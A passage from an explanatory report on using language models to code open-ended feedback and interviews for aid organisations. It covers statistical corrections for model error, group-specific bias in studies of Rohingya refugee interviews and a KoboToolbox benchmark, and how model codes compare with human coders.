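A text that nobody coded keeps its prediction as its corrected outcome. In the waiting-times case, each comment had a 0.06 chance of selection (300 in 5,000), and the prediction for an unflagged comment is 0.1. If a coder finds a complaint in an unflagged comment, its corrected outcome is 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 0.06, or 15.1. If the coder finds none, it is 0.1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.06, or about −1.6. These values don't describe individual comments, because the prediction error in each coded comment is scaled up to represent about 17 comments. The corrected outcomes of all 5,000 comments average 26.8 percent, apart from small differences caused by the splitting.

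The analyst then uses the corrected outcomes in place of the model's labels in a regression on, for example, district, gender and year. In large samples, the coefficients and margins are valid no matter how biased the labels are, and a bad model only makes the estimates less precise. Egami and colleagues used a model that was right 57 percent of the time on a dataset of toxic language, and its uncorrected share was off by 35 points. Correcting it with 100 human codes removed the bias, but the typical error was 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 points from the human codes alone.

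### Comparing groups

Corrected outcomes suit group comparisons because each correction affects only its own group's average. In the clinic example, 20 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B could not afford the fees, but the model's figures were 21 percent for group A and 19 percent for group B. If staff code a random 150 comments from each group, they will find, on average, that the model's figure is 1 point too high for group A and about 6 points too low for group B. On average, the corrected share is therefore higher for group B, as it should be.

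The margin on the difference would still be about 7 points, more than the 5-point difference. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 310 coded comments in each group. Using human codes alone, with 150 comments per group, would give a margin of more than 9 points.

Estimating one set of error rates for both groups saves work but can distort the comparison between them more than leaving the figures uncorrected. In the clinic example, the model's figures are 2.6 points too low on average, and adding 2.6 points to both groups leaves group A's false lead unchanged at 2.25 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widens that lead to 3.4 points, because it divides the gap by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.66 here.

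Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined language models grading two other models' exam answers. In biology, Se + Sp − 1 was about 0.3 lower for one set of answers than for the other. Using the same error rates for both sets produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends calculating Se + Sp − 1, with its margin of error, separately for each group before sharing error rates. If the two values clearly differ, the groups need separate corrections. Similar values don't prove that sharing is safe, because a small sample can hide a real difference.

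A simple random sample may also contain very few comments from a small group. If group B supplied a tenth of the comments, a sample of 300 would contain about 30 of them, and only 7 or 8 would be about fees. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), which compared versions of an AI system, found that even 48 checked items per version were too few for a precise corrected figure. With only 7 or 8 fee comments, the sample may include none that the model missed, and a careless analyst will then treat the model's sensitivity as exactly 100 percent.

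Staff can code more comments from a small group and give those comments less weight in the overall totals, but this leaves less coding for the other groups. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) estimated how polite raters of different ages found a set of emails, and collected more of the human ratings from the age groups that the model predicted worst. This cut the average error for raters over 50 from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but the average error across all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1.

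### Rare codes

In the bribery example, 2 percent of comments reported a request for a bribe and the model flagged 6.5 percent. A random sample of 300 would contain about six true reports, so an estimate of sensitivity would depend on those few comments.

The plain difference estimator does badly here too. Its margin would be about 2.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the human codes alone, because the model's many false alarms add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness in the original prediction-powered method and introduces the tuning to remove it. The tuned estimator's margin would be about 1.4 points. All these margins are approximate because there are only six cases, and *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a paper on the GLIDE software library, suggests the bootstrap as an alternative for small samples.

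Sampling flagged comments at a higher rate, with known probabilities, helps more. If the charity has 5,000 comments, the model flags 325, and staff code 150 of these and 150 of the others, they will see about 38 reports of bribery instead of the six expected in a simple random sample of 300. The margin of error falls to about 1.1 points.

The remaining uncertainty comes almost entirely from the reports the model missed, about 20 among 4,675 unflagged comments. Each one that a coder finds counts as 31 in the estimate. There is about a one in two chance that the sample of 150 unflagged comments contains none. The estimate would then be about 1.6 percent, and its margin of error would not account for the missed reports. Coding more unflagged comments is the only way to reduce this risk.

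Egami and colleagues tested their method on a moderately rare code, using 10,000 bills from the US Congress, of which 1,000 concerned the economy. GPT-3, an early language model, labeled 90 percent of the bills correctly, but a program that never applied the code would have done as well. The corrected regression intervals still contained the true values about as often as they should, while intervals based on the raw labels did not.

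### Error rates from another place or period

Whether an organisation can reuse an earlier measurement of its model's errors depends on what has changed since then.

If the share of complaints changes but the model's sensitivity and specificity do not, Rogan–Gladen still works and the difference estimator does not. Suppose complaints about waiting times fall to 10 percent of comments. The model will flag 9.4 percent. Rogan–Gladen with the old rates returns 10 percent, but the difference estimator adds the old 6-point gap and returns 15.4 percent. The gap depends on how common the code is, and it is only 0.6 points when complaints make up 10 percent of comments.

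Angelopoulos and colleagues adapt their method to this situation. They used human labels from 2013 to help count plankton in underwater images from 2014, because the main change between those years was in how often plankton appeared.

If the error rates have changed, reusing the old ones can produce a false trend. Suppose the true share stays at 27.5 percent, but a new hotline brings in longer, more rambling messages, and specificity drops from 97 to 90 percent. The model now flags 26 percent of messages instead of 21. Applying Rogan–Gladen with last year's rates gives 35 percent, so the charity would report a rise of about 8 points in complaints although the true share had not changed. The uncorrected figures would have shown a rise of only 5 points.

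Sometimes an impossible result reveals the mismatch. If the model flags 2 percent of comments in a quiet district, the old rates give an estimate of −1 percent, because at those rates false alarms alone should make up 2.7 percent of comments. Edwards and colleagues advise ruling out error rates that produce such results. But most mismatches give a believable figure, so the only reliable protection is to have people code a new random sample in each place and period.

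Design-based supervised learning does not cover a complaint line that stays open, because Egami and colleagues assume that the whole collection is available when sampling starts, as it is with a finished survey. An organisation running such a line can treat each month or quarter as a separate collection and sample from it.

### What a correction leaves alone

All these methods treat the human codes as correct. If reviewers miss a fifth of group B's complaints because people in that group tend to hint at problems, the correction will put group B's complaint rate at 20 percent instead of the true 25, the same as group A's. The methods also assume that each comment has one right code, which may not hold for judgements such as whether a comment is offensive.

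The corrections apply only to totals and comparisons. Staff who know that 26.8 percent of the comments are complaints still do not know which 395 of the 3,950 unflagged comments are complaints.

### Free software

A spreadsheet is enough to correct a single share with the difference estimator or its tuned version. Free software is available for regressions, design-based supervised learning and bootstrap margins.

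| Software | Runs in | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Ausvet's calculator | Web browser | Rogan–Gladen for one share |
| testerror | R | Rogan–Gladen, and methods that allow for uncertain error rates |
| ppi_py | Python | Prediction-powered inference |
| dsl | R | Design-based supervised learning |
| ipd | R | Several methods, including prediction-powered inference, through one interface |

Ausvet, an epidemiology consultancy, runs the calculator *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*. According to its instructions, results below 0 or above 100 percent are inconsistent with the error rates entered. Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a guide to the testerror package, cautions that exact error rates are very hard to obtain in practice. Edwards and colleagues have published their Rogan–Gladen code in R and Python. The developers of ipd updated it in May 2026, according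 to its manual, *Inference on Predicted Data* (2026).

The dsl package can also correct codes used as explanatory variables, for example when an evaluator asks whether people who mention debt are more likely to leave a programme. Most of the other packages correct only outcomes. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), design-based supervised learning usually produced estimates closer to those from the full set of human codes than prediction-powered inference did, but it was occasionally unstable. The researchers could not identify the cause, but they suspect the weights, which become very large when some texts have a tiny chance of selection.

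## Comparisons with expert coders on testimony from displaced people

Correcting each group's figures separately takes a lot of human coding, so an organisation needs to know whether models make different errors for different groups. The most direct test is to have trained people and a model code the same testimony, then check whether the model's mistakes depend on who was speaking. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) applied this test to interviews with refugees and their neighbours in Bangladesh, using models that are now long superseded. In 2026 KoboToolbox, an open-source platform that aid agencies use to collect data, tested much newer models, but on AI-written testimony.

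### The Rohingya interviews

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, and many of them live in refugee camps near Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. In 2,407 interviews, Rohingya parents and Bangladeshi parents living nearby described their hopes for their eldest child. A typical interview had 12 or 13 questions, with answers of about 14 words each. The parents spoke Bengali or Rohingya, and the researchers worked with machine translations into English. A household survey recorded each family's refugee status, schooling, income and other characteristics.

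Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, using a codebook they had built from a close reading of some of them. Ashwin and colleagues tested 19 of its codes, several of which depend on fine distinctions. For example, the codebook classed a concrete goal, such as the child becoming a doctor, as an "ambition", and an intangible one, such as living with dignity, as a religious or secular "aspiration". Other codes recorded whether parents had the money, information and determination to help the child reach these goals, or were relying on God. The sociologists coded each question and answer separately, so one interview involved about 240 yes-or-no decisions.

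Ashwin and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they call ChatGPT, and to two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one tuned for conversation. Their instructions would still count as good practice. They wrote a full definition and four worked examples for each code, and had each model interpret an answer before labelling it. The definition of religious aspirations, for instance, excluded religious activities that the child had already taken up.

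They also tested iQual, a method some of them had developed earlier, which trains a separate small classifier for each code on the sociologists' decisions. The software turns each answer into numbers, such as word counts, and fits several standard classifiers, from logistic regression to small neural networks. It keeps the one that best predicts the human codes on answers left out of the fitting. The team then compared all the coders on 200 interviews kept out of training. The last column of the table shows each error rate multiplied by the 240 decisions in a typical interview.

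| Coder | Average F1 score | Accuracy | Wrong decisions per interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| iQual | 0.54 | 96.9% | 7 |
| ChatGPT | 0.41 | 90.9% | 22 |
| Llama 2 | 0.29 | 85.4% | 35 |
| Llama 2, chat version | 0.27 | 85.1% | 36 |

iQual beat all three language models on 18 of the 19 codes. It was far from perfect itself, and an F1 score of 0.54 would be too low for finding individual cases. The team also had ChatGPT write reworded versions of the coded answers, to give iQual more training material, but this lowered its scores about as often as it raised them.

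Most of the language models' errors were false alarms. All three models applied most codes too often, as the theory predicts when codes are rare and specificity is imperfect. The examples in the prompts may have made this worse. The prompt for religious aspirations had two examples where the code applied and two where it did not, although most codes were rare in the interviews.

ChatGPT raised more false alarms for some codes than for others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT found them about 3 times as often. An organisation relying on ChatGPT would have correctly concluded that secular aspirations were more common, but would have been badly misled if it had used the ratio to split a budget between religious and secular schooling.

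### Errors that depended on the speaker

For each code, Ashwin and colleagues calculated the model's error in each interview and used a regression to test whether family characteristics predicted it. These included refugee status, the parent's schooling, the sex of the household head, the number of children, the age and sex of the eldest child, assets, income and experience of trauma. They then used an F-test to check whether these characteristics together predicted the error better than chance would. By Ludwig and colleagues' formula, the coefficient on refugee status is the false gap the model would create between refugees and hosts who were alike in the other respects.

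At the usual 5 percent threshold, the test would flag about one of 19 codes by chance. It flagged one for iQual and many for the language models. In the first nine regressions in the appendix to *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, it flagged six codes for ChatGPT and three for each version of Llama 2. ChatGPT was the most accurate of the three, so choosing the most accurate language model would not have avoided the problem. But the Llama models' errors were noisier, which makes a pattern harder to detect.

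The size of the bias matters more than the number of codes flagged. For one code, ChatGPT's error differed by 3.9 percentage points between refugees and hosts, by 4.4 points between male- and female-headed households, and by 0.6 points for each year of the parent's schooling. The difference between refugees and hosts on that code was 6.1 points for the basic Llama 2 and 1.5 points for iQual. The differences the researchers wanted to measure were also small. In the six codes they plotted, every gap between refugees and hosts, or between parents of boys and parents of girls, was within about 6 points of zero.

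The regressions also controlled for the interview round. For another code, ChatGPT's error differed by 8.8 points between rounds, so an evaluator using ChatGPT's codes to compare rounds could have mistaken that difference for a change in what parents wanted.

ChatGPT's errors changed the finding on low educational ambitions. According to the sociologists' codes, refugees were more likely than hosts to voice low ambitions for their child's schooling, and the difference was statistically significant. ChatGPT's codes showed a small difference in the opposite direction, which could have been chance. They also showed significantly lower ambitions among parents whose eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' codes did not. When the team used iQual to extend the coding to more interviews, they found weak evidence that parents of boys were less likely to have low ambitions. A programme that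 relied on ChatGPT might have overlooked refugee families and focused on encouraging the parents of sons.

The bias test probably makes iQual look better than it is. The regressions cover 667 interviews, but the team kept only 200 out of training, so iQual was probably trained on most of the 667. A classifier makes fewer errors on texts it was trained on. The F1 scores do not have this problem because they come only from the 200 held-out interviews.

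Translation may explain some of the difference between groups. Interviews in Rohingya went through a Bengali transcript before machine translation into English, while interviews in Bengali skipped that step. If the English text was worse for refugees, a model would make more mistakes on their answers even if it treated both groups alike. An organisation would get the same false gap whether the cause was the translation or the model, but if it was the translation, improving it might fix the gap without changing the model.

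### Whether to train a small classifier instead

Ashwin and colleagues argue that an organisation needs expert codes anyway to check a language model for bias, so it might as well use them to train a small classifier. In 2023 they called this "probably preferable". Their 2025 journal version added Llama 3, a later Meta model. They still concluded that language models' errors depended on the speaker, but wrote only that training a classifier "may be preferable".

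This argument assumes that the hand-coded data needed to check a model are also enough to train a classifier. The sociologists had coded 789 interviews, or nearly 10,000 answers. A charity that codes 300 comments to correct its totals would have only about six examples of a code that applies to 2 percent of comments, which is too few to train a useful classifier.

The argument also depends on how good the language models are. iQual did better than GPT-3.5, but nobody seems to have compared it with a model from 2026 on these interviews, so how the two would compare is largely unknown. A charity that already has thousands of coded comments could test both iQual and a newer model on a held-out portion. It could also use either one to generate the predictions for design-based supervised learning.

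### The KoboToolbox benchmark

In April 2026, Marston and colleagues tested 20 models from six developers in 46 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. They released the results in June. The models had to decide what a camp resident most needs, which is the kind of task an aid agency would give a model.

Marston and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write 150 answers in English to a question about needs that aid in the camp had not met. They thought it wrong to test AI on real interviews with refugees without asking them again, because the refugees had agreed to be interviewed so that agencies could assess needs and plan programmes. They also thought it unjustified to interview people only for this test.

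For each answer, the researchers set the main need, any competing needs, the length, the difficulty of the language and one of 16 styles of speaking. They deliberately included many answers that only implied the need or were mostly off topic. Staff with field experience compared the answers with real interview transcripts and had the answers revised over nine rounds.

Two experienced coders then chose the main need in each answer from nine categories. Seven were needs: food, medical treatment, physical safety, income, education, water and sanitation, and "inclusivity", which covers discrimination and exclusion. The other two were "Other" and "Unrelated response". The coders disagreed on 5.3 percent of answers (alpha = 0.938), and a lead researcher settled those cases. Each model received the same codebook.

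Thirty-two of the 46 configurations reached the usual threshold for reliable coding, an alpha of 0.80. Six fell in the tentative range and eight were unreliable. The best was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with medium reasoning, at 0.922, close to the two humans' agreement with each other. The worst was Mistral Large 3, at 0.169, and its answers changed between runs on a third of the transcripts. Most differences among the 32 reliable configurations were too small to distinguish from chance.

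Marston and colleagues also scored how wrong each answer was. A model received 1 point for the main need, 0.5 for another need the speaker presented as important, 0.15 for a topic that was mentioned but was not a need, and 0 for an unrelated or unusable code. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the main need 92.6 percent of the time and another important need 6.6 percent of the time. Only 0.9 percent of its codes had no basis in the text, and its overall score was 95.9 percent.

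Half credit for naming a secondary need makes sense if staff will read the answers and only need to be pointed to a real concern, but in a count of main needs it is an error. Anthropic's models made this error more often than other models with similar scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning chose a secondary need 13.4 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, although their scores were almost the same.

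GPT-oss-120b is also an open-weights model, so an organisation can download it and run it on its own servers. Because it reached an alpha of 0.876, Marston and colleagues were able to recommend an option that does not send refugees' words to a commercial service.

### How much reasoning helps

Marston and colleagues report that turning on a model's reasoning setting raised its score by 10 to 15 points, but their full results show a gain of that size only for models that did poorly without it.

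| Model | Score without the setting | Best score with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 77.5 | 92.9 | 15.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4 | 89.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.3 | 93.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.4 | 91.0 | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9 | 92.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5 | 95.9 | 0.4 |

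Some of the stronger models may reason by default, which would shrink the measured gain from turning reasoning on. More reasoning did not always help, as GPT-5.4 scored 95.2 at its low setting and 92.6 at its highest. A charity using a small or cheap model can benefit from turning reasoning on, but one using a leading model can expect little from raising the setting further.

### Needs that the models misread

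Marston and colleagues examined 14 models more closely, each at its best reasoning setting. Nearly all of them made a disproportionate number of errors on physical safety, and most did on income and on water and sanitation. Food and medical treatment were much easier to code. The researchers attribute the difference to people naming hunger or illness directly but often describing danger through what happened to them, sometimes because speaking openly is risky. Weaker models also relied on keywords, for example by coding answers that mentioned children as requests for education.

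Discrimination was difficult for a different reason. If clinic staff turn a woman away because of her ethnicity, her answer mentions both a clinic and a refusal. The codebook required the inclusivity code when discrimination was the barrier, but six of the 14 models often used the code for the denied service instead. An agency reading those codes might send more medicine to a clinic that would still turn her away. GPT-oss-120b was one of the six, despite its high alpha.

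The evidence on individual models is limited because only 19 of the 150 answers were about discrimination. Marston and colleagues called a model strong if it coded more than 91 percent of them correctly, or at least 18. A model that got 17 right was "moderate", and one that got 15 right was weak. Even a score of 18 out of 19 is compatible with a true success rate from about 75 to 99 percent.

These grades are fragile, since a single answer could be enough to change one. The paper's text rates GPT-5.4's performance on discrimination as moderate, while the results table lists it as a strength, and one answer could account for the difference. The text and the table also disagree on how many models struggled with safety (13 or 14), income (11 or 13) and water and sanitation (10 or 13). These discrepancies don't change the broad pattern, but they make the grades too unreliable for an organisation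 to use in choosing between models.

No model was strong at using "Other". Forty answers were about needs outside the list, such as clothing, electricity, heating and housing. Every model miscoded at least four of them, and five models miscoded nine or more. They tended to pick the nearest category on the list instead. Evaluators of government consultation tools have found the same tendency. If a cold winter creates a need for heating and the model files those comments under income, the "Other" count will not grow and nobody will see a reason to add a code for heating.

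### Review tiered by theme

Marston and colleagues propose that staff review all answers coded as physical safety, discrimination, income, or water and sanitation, where models are weakest, and only spot-check those coded as food or medical treatment. The models took 94 percent less time than people to code the answers, so some of the time saved is available for review.

However, a review that starts from the model's codes misses the cases the model coded as something else, as in the example of abuse disclosures. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers describe clinics turning people away because they are refugees. The model codes 45 of them as discrimination and 15 as medical treatment, along with 200 answers that really are about medical treatment. Staff will read and confirm all 45, but a spot check of 20 answers coded as medical treatment will probably find only one or two of the other 15.

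Marston and colleagues recognise that coding an answer as food can hide a safety problem. They suggest that software show reviewers whether each secondary theme in an answer is relevant or merely mentioned. Human coders made those ratings in their study, so a working system would need another source for them. It could ask the model to list every need in an answer, not only the main one, and send any answer that involves safety or discrimination to a person. Nobody has tested how many hidden cases this would find.

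### What each study can show

The scores from the two studies are not comparable, though they seem to point to opposite conclusions. Ashwin and colleagues' models made 19 decisions about each 14-word fragment of a translated conversation, many of which depended on subtle distinctions. KoboToolbox's models read a whole answer in English and chose one main need from nine categories. The gap between an F1 score of 0.41 and an alpha of 0.92 is partly due to three years of progress in language models and partly due to an easier task, but the two studies cannot show how much each contributed.

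The benchmark is good evidence that current models can apply a clear codebook to clear English about as consistently as trained people. It also shows which needs the models tend to miss. It is weaker evidence about feedback from real people, which may include several languages, bad translations and poor transcription. Marston and colleagues call whether the results transfer to real interviews the most important open question.

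Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, so it might have had an advantage in coding them. It came fourth of the 14 models by overall score and joint tenth by alpha, so any advantage was small. However, if text written by one model is easier for all the models to code than human speech, every alpha in the study is too high, and comparing the models with each other would not reveal this.

KoboToolbox also has an interest in the result, because it has built AI coding into its own software. The people who made the reference codes had no part in writing the prompts, and the researchers published the results for all 46 configurations, including those that performed badly. The researchers did not register the protocol in advance or have outsiders review it. They call for replication by researchers with no ties to the tools.

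The benchmark's most important limit for decisions about groups is that its texts include no information on speakers' refugee status, sex or schooling, so it cannot produce error rates by group. Marston and colleagues write that no published research had covered language-model coding in displacement settings. They overlooked the Rohingya study, which had been available since 2023 and would have given them reason to compare error rates between groups.

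High accuracy limits the size of a false gap between groups but doesn't rule one out. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the human codes on 7.4 percent of answers. If all of those errors fell on one of two equally large groups, it would miscode 14.8 percent of that group's answers. This could create a false gap of up to 14.8 points if the errors all favoured the same code. Real errors are very unlikely to be so concentrated, but a gap a quarter of that size would be about as large as the one ChatGPT created between refugees and hosts in the example above.

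### No repeat with current models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated Ashwin and colleagues' test on real interviews with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), which compared the themes in language models' summaries of life-story interviews with those in the original interviews. The themes shifted in ways that depended on the speaker, and the researchers concluded that the models were less suitable for comparing experiences across racial groups or for studying men's emotions. Many of the shifts were small, and the researchers thought that some models might still be good enough to use. The models summarised the interviews rather than applying a codebook, so the study gives no error rates for codes.

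Other current evidence comes from experiments that change cues to the speaker's identity. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), for example, tests 19 models this way. Such experiments can show that a model responds to these cues, but not how much its errors would distort a comparison between real groups of programme users.

A repeat would require little new fieldwork because the 789 coded interviews from Cox's Bazar and the household data already exist. Researchers could keep the transcripts private by running an open-weights model on their own computers. They would need to settle whether the parents' consent covers this use, the same question that led KoboToolbox to use invented refugees.

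## Comparisons on survey answers, and whether human coding is a fair standard

Much beneficiary feedback is only a line or two under a survey question, often in a language other than English, whereas an interview gives people room to explain themselves. Several researchers have tested models on texts closer to such feedback. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used answers from Germany about why people take part in a survey panel. *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* (Hudde and Taflinger, 2026) used young Americans' answers on whether they would date a supporter of the other political party. *AI in qualitative research*, a post by Singh and Kumar for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), used descriptions of people's jobs from a phone survey in Tanzania. *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) used social media comments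 in Bengali, which are as informal as many messages to a hotline.

| Study | Texts | Categories | Models | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von der Heyde and colleagues | 5,072 answers in German | 22 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Mistral NeMo | Two survey researchers |
| Singh and Kumar | Over 4,000 answers in Swahili | 21 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral models | The survey's coders |
| Hudde and Taflinger | 1,419 answers in English | 15 | Eight models available in early 2026 | The two researchers who wrote the codebook |
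| Pramanik and colleagues | 500 comments in Bengali | Four questions with 2 to 8 labels each | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Human annotators |

### Answers that fit no category

The German panel members had given each reason on a separate line, so most answers contained a single idea. The two researchers coding them agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.91. GPT-4o, the best of the three models, did much worse, with an average F1 score across categories of about 0.7, whether its prompt only listed the categories, also defined them, or also gave one example of each. An older type of classifier, trained on about 5,000 hand-coded answers from the same panel, had a median F1 of 0.83 across categories, compared with 0.72 for the best prompted model.

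Von der Heyde and colleagues considered the results satisfactory only after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 4,048 coded answers, and its average F1 on the other 1,024 rose to 0.87. Few charities have 4,000 coded answers, and one that does has already done most of the coding for a single survey. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a question asked every year, as in this panel.

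The prompted models' errors were concentrated in a few categories. The models' F1 scores were about 0.9 for common reasons such as the payment, interest and fun, but between 0.02 and 0.3 for the catch-all categories. One of these, "no reason", covered replies such as "don't know" and "xxx". GPT-4o returned no category for more than 60 percent of these replies. "Other" was among the five most common categories in the human coding, but the models used it much less often.

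These errors also change the totals for the other categories. If a tenth of answers are empty and drop out of the count, a reason that 18 percent of people gave will appear to come from 20 percent. In the German study, the shares of the three leading reasons stayed close to the human figures, so their ranking would have stayed the same. The smaller categories were less reliable. Mistral NeMo, for example, applied the codes for expressing an opinion and helping society to too many answers.

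The instructions may have contributed, because the German prompt told the models to make their best guess even if it was hard, which could discourage them from using "Other". By contrast, Pramanik and colleagues told models to choose "Other" if a comment's topic was unclear, "Neutral" if its sentiment was unclear, and "No" if they could not tell whether it was hateful or sarcastic. The human annotators had the same rules. The table shows how many of the 500 comments received each label.

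| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: other | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |
| Sentiment: neutral | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Sentiment: negative | 90 | 231 | 23 | 29 | 19 |
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

Three of the models put most comments into the default labels. On average, the four models missed about 80 percent of the hateful comments and 75 percent of the sarcastic ones. Claude used the defaults less, but it found more than twice as many negative comments as people did. A charity using these tools to track dissatisfaction would have seen far too little of it or far too much, depending on the model.

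Pramanik and colleagues call this pattern "instruction-induced label collapse". But all four models had the same default rule, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the language or the subject. Claude's results also show that the rule alone did not determine the outcome. An organisation can test the effect on its own data by coding the same few hundred comments with both instructions. If the totals differ much, the coding of doubtful comments depends on the prompt, and staff should write explicit rules for them.

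### Why the results differ

Singh and Kumar's models matched the human codes for 80 to 87 percent of the Swahili job descriptions. A smaller model, adapted to Swahili and trained on labelled answers, matched 89.3 percent. Many of the errors involved short answers or jobs that fit two categories, such as "selling chickens", which could be farming or retail. The human coders could often use the interviewer's follow-up questions or other parts of the survey, while the models saw only the answer. Some of the models' errors were therefore due to missing information. An organisation could supply it by including the question and any follow-up in the prompt.

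Hudde and Taflinger's study is the most favourable to models, and it used the newest ones. The researchers read the answers, wrote a codebook and agreed on a code for each answer. They then gave two master's students and eight models the same two pages of instructions. The students' agreement with the researchers' codes was 0.65 and 0.66 (kappa), and with each other 0.60. Against the researchers' codes, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.72 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.71, and GPT-5.2 also beat both students. The cheapest models from OpenAI and Mistral did considerably worse than the students. Adding 200 hand-coded answers to the prompt helped every model except GPT-5 nano, and helped most with the codes that a model had applied poorly.

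They also tested whether a conclusion would change depending on who did the coding. The same respondents had rated fictional dating profiles, some of which revealed the person's politics. Respondents whose written answers were coded as unwilling to date across party lines reacted strongly against profiles from the other party, and those coded as willing hardly reacted. The estimates were almost identical whether the researchers, the students or any of the models had done the coding. This test used only the four broad groups of codes (willing, unwilling, depends, and other), so it does not show the same for the 15 detailed codes. The study did not compare the models' error rates for different kinds of respondent, such as men and women.

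The four studies' results look more different than they are because the studies use different measures. An F1 score averaged across categories gives a category with 30 answers the same weight as one with 1,000. Singh and Kumar report accuracy, which counts every answer equally and so can hide failures on rare jobs. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since a job is usually easier to classify than a motive or sarcasm.

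The effect of language is harder to isolate, because none of these researchers had models code the same answers in two languages. The Swahili results look better than the German ones, even though German is well represented in the text that models learn from and Swahili is not. The worst German errors were on replies like "xxx", so the language did not cause them. These studies therefore give an organisation working in, say, Hausa or Rohingya little basis for predicting how well a model will do.

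### People and models disagree about the same texts

All these comparisons count a model as wrong when it differs from the human code. That rule is questionable for Hudde and Taflinger's data, in which two students with the same instructions often chose different codes. Neither student chose the researchers' code for 17 percent of the answers, and in some of these cases the researchers may have had the unusual reading.

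Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this rule directly. They took 14 published political science studies, chose one concept from each, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts at random. Thirteen models and the three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, then decided whether the concept applied to each text. The researchers worked separately and did not discuss difficult cases, so that they would have no information the models lacked.

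Agreement among the human coders varied widely. Their alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but slightly below zero, no better than chance, for emotive language in parliament. Models also tended to agree more with the coders in studies where the coders agreed more with each other. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the coders' average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the coders' average was 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

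Nakamura and colleagues then checked whether the models disagreed with people on the same texts that people disagreed about among themselves. They compared each model with one person, separating the texts on which the other two people agreed from those on which they did not. In the seven more reliable studies, models matched this person on about 89 percent of texts when the other two agreed and on 66 percent when they did not. The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts that people disagreed about.

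Specialists also disagreed more often on the texts that divided the models. Five specialists coded texts from two of the studies, half of them texts on which the models agreed most and half on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other on 93 percent of the texts where the models agreed most and 60 percent of those where they agreed least. The 165 crowd workers, whom Nakamura and colleagues recruited online and paid to code 20 texts each, agreed with the three researchers less often than the models did.

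The researchers conclude that when a model and a person code an answer differently, the model is not necessarily wrong. Their evidence supports this for recent models and careful but untrained coders. They acknowledge that trained coders would probably agree with each other more, which would set a higher standard for the models. The pattern did not hold in the German study, where two people agreed almost perfectly and the models still did badly.

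### Equal agreement can hide unequal errors

Agreement rates, like overall accuracy, can hide errors that differ between groups. Suppose two people each code 100 comments, half from group A and half from group B. Each finds 15 complaints per group, but they disagree on 20 comments, 10 in each group. Their alpha is 0.53. A model also disagrees with the first person on 20 comments, but it wrongly finds 10 complaints in group A and misses 10 in group B. Its alpha with that person is also 0.53. But it finds complaints in 50 percent of group A's comments and 10 percent of group B's, while each person found them in 30 percent of each group's comments.

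This is an extreme case, but Nakamura and colleagues, unlike Ashwin and colleagues with the refugee interviews, did not test whether the models' disagreements depended on the speaker. An organisation comparing groups therefore still needs error rates for each group.

### Clearer codebooks, targeted review and bounds

Nakamura and colleagues recommend improving the codebook before judging the coder. They tested this on one of their least reliable tasks, deciding whether advice to American presidents in Cold War crises was about the adversary's politics. A longer codebook with clearer definitions, exclusions and rules for mixed cases raised alpha among the three human coders from 0.27 to 0.64. With this codebook, several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models did worse, perhaps because they could not follow the longer instructions.

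In their procedure, staff code a small random sample by hand and fix the rules that cause disagreement. They then run several models on more texts, read the ones on which the models differ, and revise the codebook. This directs staff to the difficult comments, but it cannot find errors that all the models share. In the Bengali study, the models nearly always agreed that a comment was not sarcastic, and they missed most of the sarcastic ones. Staff who read only the disputed comments would have missed many of these too, so they still need to read a random sample.

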